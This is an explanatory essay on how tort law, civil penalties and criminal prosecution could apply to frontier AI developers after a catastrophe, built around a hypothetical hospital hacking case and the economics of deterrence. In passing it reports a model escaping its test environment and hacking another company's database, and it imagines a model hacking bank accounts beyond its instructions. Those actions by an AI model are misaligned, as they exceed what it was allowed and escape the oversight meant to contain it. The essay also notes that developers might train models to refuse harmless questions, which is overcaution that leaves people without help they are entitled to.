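# Civil and criminal liability for catastrophic AI harm

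## What does it mean to be liable, and why is a catastrophe a hard case?

Liability for AI harm is a person's or company's legal responsibility for injury that an AI system causes. Most of the law that governs it is older than AI. A developer whose system hurts someone may owe compensation to the victim or a penalty to the government. If a crime took place, the people responsible may face a fine or a prison term. The hardest questions concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at the largest scale, and catastrophic harm, which statutes and bills usually define as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Legislators often define frontier developers by how much they spend or how much computing power goes into a model (for example, more than 10^26 operations).

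### The hospital case

Suppose a frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it has strong hacking ability, but releases it anyway. Someone then uses it to disable hospital systems across a region. Sixty people die, and the losses come to $900 million.

The case is invented, but recent events make it easier to imagine. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes two. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic delayed a model's public release because the model could attack computer systems. In July, an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database on its own. More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

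In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a similar case in which a company releases a system without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law. In the hospital case, however, the developer did check, and people died.

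### Three kinds of legal action

Three kinds of legal action could follow an AI catastrophe, possibly all at once. CALI's open textbook *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* points out that a driver who causes a serious crash can face both a lawsuit and a prosecution. Different parties bring these two actions and seek different remedies.

| | Tort suit | Civil penalty | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
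| Who brings it | Injured people or companies, or the families of the dead | A government body, often an attorney general | A state or federal prosecutor |
| What they must prove | The defendant wrongfully caused their loss | The defendant broke a rule, whether or not anyone came to harm | The defendant committed a crime, usually with a guilty state of mind |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
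| Who receives the money | The plaintiff | The government | The government, if the sentence includes a fine |

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to pay for the risks they create, defines it roughly this way in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. Car crashes, medical malpractice and a punch in the face all qualify. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to property may have to pay its owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering. A court may add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. According to Weil, these require malice or recklessness (consciously disregarding a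 substantial and unjustified risk), and the Constitution limits their size relative to the compensation.

A civil penalty is a debt to the government for breaking a rule. Justia's dictionary entry *civil penalties* gives the example of failing to get a necessary permit. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, *Civil Remedies*, describes a typical clause. A financial institution that wilfully breaks certain federal rules owes the United States up to $25,000 or the amount of the transaction (capped at $100,000), whichever is greater. The government does not have to show an injury. If a statute required the developer in the hospital case to disclose its test results and it hid them, the government could seek a penalty before any attack took place. Under a clause like the one for financial institutions, the families of the dead would receive none of the money.

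Only criminal cases can lead to prison, except for people who defy court orders, and criminal defendants get more protection. They have a right to silence, and the government must appoint a lawyer for those who cannot afford one. Jurors must be unanimous, whereas ten out of twelve are enough in a civil case in Washington State, as Bill Bailey of the University of Washington explains in UW Law's *How do Criminal and Civil Cases Differ?*. The civil standard of proof is a "preponderance of the evidence". Lawfare, a legal affairs site, defines this as more than 50 percent, though Bailey says that the law never puts a percentage on it. The criminal standard is higher, so a jury that thought it somewhat more likely than not that the developer had been reckless could make it pay damages but would have to acquit it of a crime.

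### What the families would have to prove

The families would most likely sue for negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service lists four things a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered an injury for which courts give a remedy, and the breach caused the injury. For some torts, called strict liability torts, the plaintiff need not prove carelessness but must still prove causation and harm.

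The patients who died had no contract with the developer and had perhaps never heard of it, but that does not bar a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, with or without a contract. The duty is much narrower for other kinds of loss. Courts have been reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, and Ramakrishnan adds that emotional injury counts only in limited circumstances. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem": if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing negligence doctrine may leave her with no one to sue. In the hospital case, the same limit could remove a large part of the $900 million, because the deaths and any ruined equipment count but the income the hospitals lost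 from cancelled operations may not.

The developer's own tests are the families' best evidence of breach. Courts consider the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A developer with a written warning in its files will struggle to deny that it could foresee the danger. It is harder to say what a reasonable developer would have done next. Courts usually look to industry standards and expert witnesses, but norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the leading technical experts have close ties to AI companies. If rival developers had released models with similar test results, the defendant would argue that it had followed industry custom.

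Proving carelessness also costs money, which can lower settlements or deter a suit altogether. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer breach from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Anat Lior of Drexel University similarly told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining its software. This approach may not help the families much. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime, but a model that does it on a criminal's instructions looks more like a working tool than a malfunctioning one. The families would probably still need the test report, which would not exist if the developer never ran the tests. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

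Causation has a factual part and a part that is closer to policy. The factual part requires that the deaths would not have happened but for the breach. Each family would have to show that the patient would have lived had the systems kept running, which may be hard if the patient was already gravely ill. The families would also have to show that the attack depended on this model. If the attacker could have done the same with a competitor's model or hired hackers, the developer can argue that its release made no difference. Somebody must first discover that the model played a part, and a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI.

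The policy part, proximate cause, concerns whether the link between breach and injury is direct enough to justify liability. In the hospital case, a criminal stands between the developer and the patients. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which misuse by a third party breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Experts and AI companies have publicly warned about serious misuse, which suggests that it is foreseeable, and a test result that flags hacking ability is stronger evidence. Some courts have nonetheless shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or hard to administer. States have differed on guns and could differ on AI. If the region crossed a state line, whether a family's case reached a jury might depend on which side of the line they were on.

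Sometimes the model's own action comes between a person's conduct and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Whether the developer should have foreseen this would be debatable. Under a 2025 California statute that Ramakrishnan cites, a defendant may not use the AI's autonomy as a defence.

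The developer, the cloud provider, the business that customised the model and the user who gave it the task could also each bear some responsibility. In states with "joint and several" liability, Weil explains, a plaintiff can collect the whole judgment from any one of the responsible parties, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Other states limit each defendant's liability to its own share. The hacker in the hospital case is unlikely to have $900 million or to turn up in court, so how much the families receive could depend largely on which rule their state follows.

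### American law at the end of 2026

Tort law, which is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, remains the default for AI. Congress has enacted no general statute on liability for AI harm. The main federal law specific to AI, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) observes that, without a comprehensive federal law that lets private persons sue over its violation (a "private right of action"), plaintiffs are turning to older claims such as negligence. Ramakrishnan reads ordinary negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a "product", which would bring in special rules on defective goods. California and New York do, however, require frontier developers by statute to adopt safety frameworks and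 report incidents.

The best-known suits concern harm to individuals. In 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to continue her suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones, so they will not produce a final ruling on what care a chatbot developer owes.

Members of Congress have proposed many federal laws on AI. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft, as described in September, would create a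 duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt (displace) state law (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own bills, including some on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027 and may drop or replace any of the existing bills.

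### Rules before harm and rules after it

The families can sue only once somebody has died. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts responses that follow harm with rules that aim to prevent it, such as licences and mandatory tests before release. A permit requirement, under which a developer needs government permission to train or release a model, could have brought the hacking result to an official's attention before the model was released, and an outside audit might have done the same. Tort law also helps prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it.

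Preventive rules require someone to predict the harm, and they can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses. Their costs fall first on developers, who typically pass them on to customers. Liability lets courts learn from what happened, but victims bear the loss in the meantime and must pursue a slow, uncertain claim to recover it. Weil argues that nobody yet knows which steps would make an advanced system safe, so liability should place the burden of finding out on the companies, which have most of the expertise. He accepts some regulation, provided that it does not displace tort suits. Van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law as a supplement to regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

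Their reasons are strongest for very large, rare harms. Negligence law develops through repeated cases. Courts have seen many car crashes and know roughly what a careful driver does. But a catastrophe may have no precedent, and the first ruling on what the developer should have done could come years after the deaths. Most viable claims also settle before judgment. Judges sometimes limit liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate, and no company can pay more than it has.

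Rarity also affects the decision to release an AI system. How much the threat of damages deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger, so the company that most underestimates the danger will be the most willing to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overvalued the prize. Experience would correct the mistake if accidents were frequent, but when a disaster may come once in decades, a reckless company can go for years without any sign that it was wrong.

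After the most extreme disasters, no lawsuit is possible, because the courts have stopped working or nobody is left to bring one. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable", and he also includes losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. The hospital case is less extreme, because the courts are open and the dead have families who can bring a claim.

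## Would the threat of paying stop a reckless release?

The developer in the hospital case had a warning in its files and released its model anyway. It might have decided differently if it had expected to pay for the deaths and damage. Economists call this effect deterrence, and it is the main reason to think that liability could prevent catastrophes as well as compensate for them.

### The basic model

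The legal scholars Guido Calabresi (1970) and Richard Posner (1972) began the economic analysis of accident law with mostly informal arguments. The economist John Prather Brown proved the central results in 1973. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, then extended them, and his *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the whole theory step by step.

In the simplest version, only one party can affect the risk. It spends an amount x on care. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

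x + p(x)h

The best level of care, which Shavell writes as x*, minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays h after every accident, however careful it was. Its expected cost is then x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so self-interest leads it to choose x*. It takes every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and no others. The court only has to measure the harm and does not need to know which precautions were available.

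Negligence leads injurers to the same level of care, x*. The court sets x* as the required care and charges h only to injurers that spent less. An injurer that spends x* owes nothing after an accident, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it must pay for any accident that follows, and the expected payment exceeds what it saves on care.

A court has more to determine under the negligence rule, because it must work out both the best level of care and how much care the injurer took. Shavell points out that if the court cannot observe a precaution, the legal standard will not include it, and the injurer has no legal reason to take it. This could apply to how hard a frontier developer's staff looked for dangerous abilities in a model.

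*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) simplifies by assuming that the parties are risk-neutral, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that the injurer knows p and h.

### The Hand formula

A judge reached much the same idea before the economists did. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave its barge unattended. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

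Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges in and out, so hasty work was easy to foresee. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone on the barge during daylight working hours, and so the owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether the same duty applied at night.

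### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. More testing and stronger safeguards would cost $200 million and cut the chance to 0.5 percent, lowering the expected harm to $250 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes therefore has a financial reason to take these precautions, because spending $200 million reduces its expected liability by $250 million.

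The Hand formula gives the same answer if P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The precaution costs $200 million (B), which is less than the $250 million of expected harm it prevents (0.5 percent of $50 billion). If P were the full 1 percent, a court would also require a $400 million precaution that prevented only $250 million of expected harm.

Liability can also affect whether the developer releases the model at all. Even if the developer takes the precaution, the release costs it $450 million, with $200 million going to the precaution and $250 million to expected damages. If it expects to earn less than that, it will not release the model.

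Now suppose the developer expects a court to hold it liable only half the time, because victims may never discover that a model played a part or may fail to prove it. The precaution then saves the developer $125 million in expected damages but still costs $200 million. The developer will skip it, although the danger to the public has not changed.

Doubling the damages restores the incentive. If the developer pays $100 billion in half of the cases, the precaution again saves $250 million. Polinsky and Shavell generalize this reasoning in *Punitive Damages*, arguing that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The multiplier is one divided by the chance of being held liable, so a developer that expects to pay one time in ten should face damages of ten times the harm. In this example that would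 be $500 billion, more than most companies have.

*Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the multiplier is "almost never necessary", because smaller awards can deter just as well, and in some cases even awards below the harm would do. Under a negligence rule, for example, a developer that skips a required precaution is liable for any catastrophe that follows, which exposes it to the whole $500 million of expected harm. If it takes the precaution, it owes nothing. With a 50% chance of escaping liability, skipping the precaution would still cost it $250 million in expected damages, more than the $200 million cost of taking it, so ordinary damages are enough to deter it.

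This result depends on proof of breach and causation, which the families in the hospital case could not count on. If a precaution prevents only half of disasters, the defendant can argue that this one would have happened anyway.

The price of the precaution matters as much as the legal rule. A strictly liable developer would buy a $20 million precaution even if it expected to pay for harm only one time in ten, because it would still save $25 million. Liability therefore gives developers a reliable reason to take cheap precautions. When a precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents, any distortion in the developer's calculation can lead to the wrong decision.

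| What changes in the example | What the precaution saves the developer | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the developer expects to pay in full | $250 million | $200 million |
| It expects to escape liability half the time | $125 million | $200 million |
| It believes the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent, not 1 percent | $125 million | $200 million |
| It expects to pay five years from now and discounts the future at 10 percent a year | About $155 million | $200 million |
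| It loses $100 million of profit to a rival during the extra testing | $250 million | $300 million |

Each of the last four rows describes a developer that would leave the precaution out.

### Misjudged odds and distant bills

Nobody knows the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, treat this uncertainty as an argument for liability, partly because companies are often best placed to find out which precautions work. A tax on AI risk would require officials to measure the risk before any harm occurred, whereas damages scale with the harm that follows. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree on liability, because it costs developers little if no harm occurs.

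But a developer that knows more than anyone else can still get the probability wrong. In the example, the precaution is worth its cost to the developer only if the developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.8 percent or more. No developer could work out from a track record whether the true figure is 0.5 percent or 1 percent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to expect that developers will be too bold more often than too fearful. Psychologists have found that people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly. Optimists may know the average risk and still believe that their own is lower. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and there has been no AI catastrophe to recall. Research on managers finds the same biases inside companies, although older companies in industries that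 have already had disasters handle rare risks better. Frontier AI developers are mostly young companies, and many of their founders are optimists because optimists are more likely to start companies.

Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and he argues that the law should make developers buy catastrophe insurance, so he has an interest in concluding that developers misjudge risk. But he draws on decades of research on floods and other hazards unrelated to AI.

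More developers make the problem worse. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one does so, and skips the precaution, is about 41 percent. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, and Trout notes that it can happen even if every developer means well. A founder who sincerely believes the model is safe does not expect to pay damages, so their size hardly matters to that founder.

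Delay also weakens deterrence. The developer pays for the precaution now and for the disaster later, perhaps after years of litigation. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the precaution in the example is no longer worth its cost if the damages are due more than about two years and four months from now. An executive may not look even that far ahead. John Downer, a scholar of catastrophic technologies whom Trout quotes, observes that managers hold their positions for a few years and that companies must satisfy investors every quarter. It is hard to hold such managers accountable for an accident that may happen once in decades.

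### Fear of falling behind

A developer may take the threat of a lawsuit seriously but fear a rival more. Trout previously argued that limited assets were the main obstacle to deterring AI companies, but he now thinks competition may matter at least as much. To show what investors expected from the race, he cites 2025 valuations of about 75 times the previous year's revenue for OpenAI and about 800 times for Elon Musk's company xAI. The leaders of these companies have also described the stakes in extreme terms. If they believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape humanity's future, a court judgment may seem minor to them.

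Competition also makes a precaution cost the developer more than it costs society. In the last row of the table, extra testing delays the release, and a rival earns $100 million that the developer would otherwise have earned. The developer counts this as a cost of testing, but most of it is a transfer from one company to another, not a loss to society. The testing may still be worth its cost to society, but the developer will not do it even if it must pay damages equal to the harm.

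One reply is that the rival faces the same law, so if both companies expect to pay for disasters, both will spend time on testing and neither will fall behind. This works when the two have similar beliefs about the risk and similar assets. It fails if one of them is too optimistic to worry about liability, lacks the money to pay, or operates where American courts cannot easily reach it.

A company that is struggling to survive has a further reason to cut corners. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners who lose their company also lose its future profits. If a huge judgment is the most likely cause of failure, the company may take more care than is efficient. But if weak earnings are the greater threat, every dollar it spends on safety brings failure closer, and it takes too little care. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position because they spend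 far more than they earn and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. He cites studies of airlines and other firms in older industries as some support. Those with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though he allows that tight budgets and difficulty in borrowing could also explain this.

Competition does not discourage some kinds of safety work. A developer that stops its language model from presenting invented claims as fact will win customers. A developer that makes its model less useful to someone attacking a hospital gains no comparable advantage, because the patients are not choosing between models. Without liability, the company has little financial reason to protect them. Liability therefore matters most for harms to people who don't choose the model, and competition also does the most to discourage work on preventing those harms.

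Safety research raises a related difficulty because rivals can copy much of it. If one developer spends $200 million on a new method for controlling models and publishes it, its rivals can use it for free. Liability gives every developer a reason to want the method, but each still has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it.

Trout offers some evidence that AI companies neglect rare disasters. He points to reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer answered "much more" when the question listed problems such as biased AI among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The survey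 cannot show how companies would respond to a different law, because it only measures what researchers want. The reports about rushed tests are more useful here, because ordinary negligence law already applied to those companies and did not lead them to test properly. A clearer or heavier threat of liability might have led them to do so.

### What happens when patients can sue

Medical malpractice is a good place to look for evidence on whether liability makes people more careful, because researchers can compare many doctors under different state laws. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The review found no link between liability risk and either avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Another group of 12 studies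 measured outcomes such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction. Seven of those found no association, and five found a significant one in some of their analyses.

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, gave reasons for caution about this result. The review pooled very different measures of liability, from subtle changes in state law to the number of claims and the price of insurance, which could hide a real effect. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Liability may seem not to improve care at hospitals with many claims, when the bad care actually led to the claims. Comparing states with stricter and looser liability laws also can't show what doctors would do if patients could not sue at all.

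The editorial also notes that doctors understand the law poorly and hardly respond to real differences in their legal risk. *Defensive Medicine*, a review of how doctors try to protect themselves against lawsuits, reports that 68 percent of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64 percent in the five states with the lowest. If doctors are almost equally afraid everywhere, a study that compares states will find little difference in their behaviour.

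Malpractice law also falls far short of the conditions in Shavell's model. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, real injuries are common, but few patients pursue claims and only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment. Many claims without merit also lead to payment. A doctor who expects to avoid paying for most injuries, but who may have to pay even after doing everything right, has a weak legal reason to be more careful. Insurance weakens the incentive further. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims, so a judgment affects many defendants mainly through their premiums.

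Doctors appear to respond more to what malpractice law requires of them than to the size of the damages they face. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records to study what happened when states changed how they define negligent care. They found evidence that quality may improve when the law begins to expect higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it fell when states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. If this holds for AI developers, clearly stating which tests a careful developer must run could do more to prevent a reckless release than increasing damages.

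How far any of this carries over from medicine to AI is debatable. Two differences favour deterrence of AI developers. A frontier developer makes a few large decisions with time to consult its lawyers, while a doctor makes many quick ones a day, and a court is more likely to hear about sixty deaths than about one misread scan. But doctors and insurers have enough accidents to learn from, while a frontier developer may have to decide about a catastrophe without having seen one.

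### Polluters, products and reactors

Environmental harm resembles an AI catastrophe more closely because the victims are often strangers to the company. Trout reports strong evidence here that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage they might do. He cites work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins on large, long-term hazards and by Judson Boomhower on drilling companies, and adds that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. This evidence is usually used to make a point about limited assets, but it also supports the basic theory that liability encourages care. If companies behave worse when bankruptcy protects them from paying, the prospect of paying must influence those that would have to. However, insurers have past drilling accidents to learn from, while a frontier AI developer and its insurer would have much less experience to use in judging the risk.

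The evidence on consumer products is mixed. Research that Trout cites finds that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, probably because companies already lose customers and reputation when they sell dangerous products. More liability can also encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how much liability already exists. These results apply best to harms suffered by a developer's own customers, and less well to harms suffered by others, such as a hospital patient who never used the model.

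Liability can change which products reach the market, and it can threaten even products that most people want. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how courts expanded product liability from the 1960s and how an insurance crisis followed in the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day care providers and even some towns, could not afford insurance or could not buy it at all. Congress eventually created a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries so that companies could keep making vaccines.

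Nuclear power is the closest parallel to a rare AI catastrophe, and the threat of paying did not prevent a major accident there. By 1979, American reactor operators carried insurance against harm to the public, and their insurer made real efforts to monitor them. Since 1975, the law had also required all operators to share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, but they would pay only after it happened. The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania still partly melted down in 1979. The operators set up an effective body to inspect one another's plants only after that accident, and they later linked it to a jointly owned insurer. Trout credits this system with raising safety standards across the industry, with help from federal regulators who could revoke a licence.

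Trout acknowledges that one accident cannot show how many others the earlier arrangements prevented. Still, the sequence fits the psychological research. The operators had owed one another this money in principle for four years, but they began to police one another once they had seen a disaster and were paying premiums in advance.

### Have AI companies changed their decisions?

Evidence from AI itself is thin. AI companies respond to legal risks they can foresee. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, and several insurers now sell cover for faulty AI products. These arrangements, which deal with small and medium losses, show that companies can price legal exposure and build it into their contracts, but they did not require anyone to withhold a model.

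Anthropic held back a model in April 2026. Fear of lawsuits could explain that decision, but so could concern for potential victims, for the company's reputation or for its relations with the government. Separating these motives would require internal documents that weigh the legal risk, or a comparison of similar developers before and after a change in the law. Public examples of companies releasing models quickly are more common.

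### Legal caution, concealment and delay

Critics of liability worry more that companies will respond to it in the wrong way than that they will ignore it. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order unnecessary tests or turn away patients whose treatment is risky. An AI developer might similarly write longer warnings, train its model to refuse harmless questions, or pay for audits designed to impress a jury. These measures cost money without making a catastrophe much less likely.

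Concealment is a more serious danger. In the worked example, suppose that a damning test report would raise the chance of liability from one half to near certainty. A developer that releases without the precaution would then face expected damages of about $500 million instead of $250 million, so it has a reason to avoid running the test or to keep the result out of writing. The incentive is strongest for a company that intends to release regardless of the result, since a company that would act on a bad result can use the test to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

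Litigation can both expose safety information and create pressure to hide it, as it did after the Three Mile Island accident. The plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out, including facts that safety experts needed. Other reactor owners then pressed the two companies to settle before the public learned more, which cut the disclosures short.

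Ball doubts that courts would send developers a clear enough signal, because few cases reach a jury and awards for similar injuries can differ strikingly. He also points out that only about half of tort compensation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the vaccine scheme. This gap is a serious objection to tort law as a way of helping victims, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on how much the defendant pays and not on who receives the money.

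Ball's broader objection concerns misuse. He compares advanced AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers do not pay when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. Since people can use intelligence for almost any purpose, he argues, almost any misuse is foreseeable, and a developer could become liable for much of what goes wrong in society. He accepts liability for a model that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people. His reasoning would exclude the hospital attack, because a criminal directed it. But the comparison with a telephone company is weaker when the developer has a report warning that its newest model is unusually good at disabling hospitals, since a telephone company does not normally have such a warning about its products.

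Weil and Arnold reply to the fear of excessive litigation by distinguishing common injuries from extreme ones. In health care, patients often get worse even when the doctor does everything right, so careful doctors face many possible lawsuits. Liability for extreme risks has a clear and rare trigger. On this view, doctors' experience is a poor guide to what would happen if developers were liable only for catastrophes. The reply is persuasive about the number of lawsuits but less persuasive about how cautious developers would become. Doctors' fears follow the actual risk only loosely, and a possible judgment of $50 billion could worry a company's lawyers even if nobody ever filed a case.

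Weil and Arnold also want transparency requirements and outside evaluations alongside liability. These would solve part of the concealment problem, because a developer cannot protect itself by choosing not to test if the law requires a test and an outsider runs it. They oppose giving developers immunity in exchange, since a company safe from lawsuits would have little reason to take precautions the rules don't require.

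Delay is harder to assess because it is sometimes the right result. In the worked example, a developer that spends three more months on safeguards is doing what liability should make it do. But liability can also block a worthwhile release when a model would bring large benefits that the developer cannot capture in its prices. Suppose users would gain $2 billion from the release, but the developer would earn only $400 million. With the precaution in place, the developer's costs and expected damages come to $450 million. It will withhold the model, and the public will lose far more than the $250 million of expected harm that it avoids. Lower damages would encourage the release but weaken the reason to take the precaution. A government that wanted both could leave the damages alone and subsidise the release.

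## Should a developer pay only if it was careless?

In the basic economic model, negligence and strict liability lead a developer to take the same care. But if a careful developer's model causes a disaster anyway, the victims bear the loss under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. The choice also affects what victims must prove, whether a developer releases a model, and how freely the developer shares it.

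### Reasonable care for a frontier model

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability mainly because it is flexible. A frontier model can do many kinds of work and cause harm in many ways, and the duty to take reasonable care can cover all of them. It applies to a company that tests its model badly, fails to protect it from theft, or uses a dangerous model only internally.

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on how the developer releases the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can look for suspicious requests, check users' identities, cut off access and correct flaws. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. A person with modest technical skill can then retrain the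 model to remove its safeguards. A developer can also release a model in stages. For example, it might give a model with strong hacking ability first to the organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

A jury in the hospital case could ask why the developer did not restrict early access to its model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with powerful models, so the developer would struggle to argue that the precaution was impractical.

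In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) predicts that courts will check whether a developer used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Courts already treat car accidents this way. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

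Ramakrishnan replies that deciding to release a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but no similar custom excuses a company that releases a model despite a serious risk of unpredictable harm. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

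The drug case offers less support than it first appears to. A drug that is too harmful for anyone has no benefits to weigh against the danger, but a frontier model may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few. A jury would have to decide whether those benefits justified the risk to a region's hospitals, and Weil doubts that judges would let the jury decide that.

### When a criminal uses the model

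Negligence law already has rules for people who make someone else's crime possible. Many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of American law by a private body of judges and scholars. Under a Restatement rule that Ramakrishnan cites, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard against such a crime, so whoever holds anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill.

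Courts also protect ordinary commerce, for example by ruling that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A ruling that the defendant owed no duty ends the case before a jury hears it, and Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to make many such rulings about AI. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He thinks it would be implausible to make either developer pay simply because it released a useful tool.

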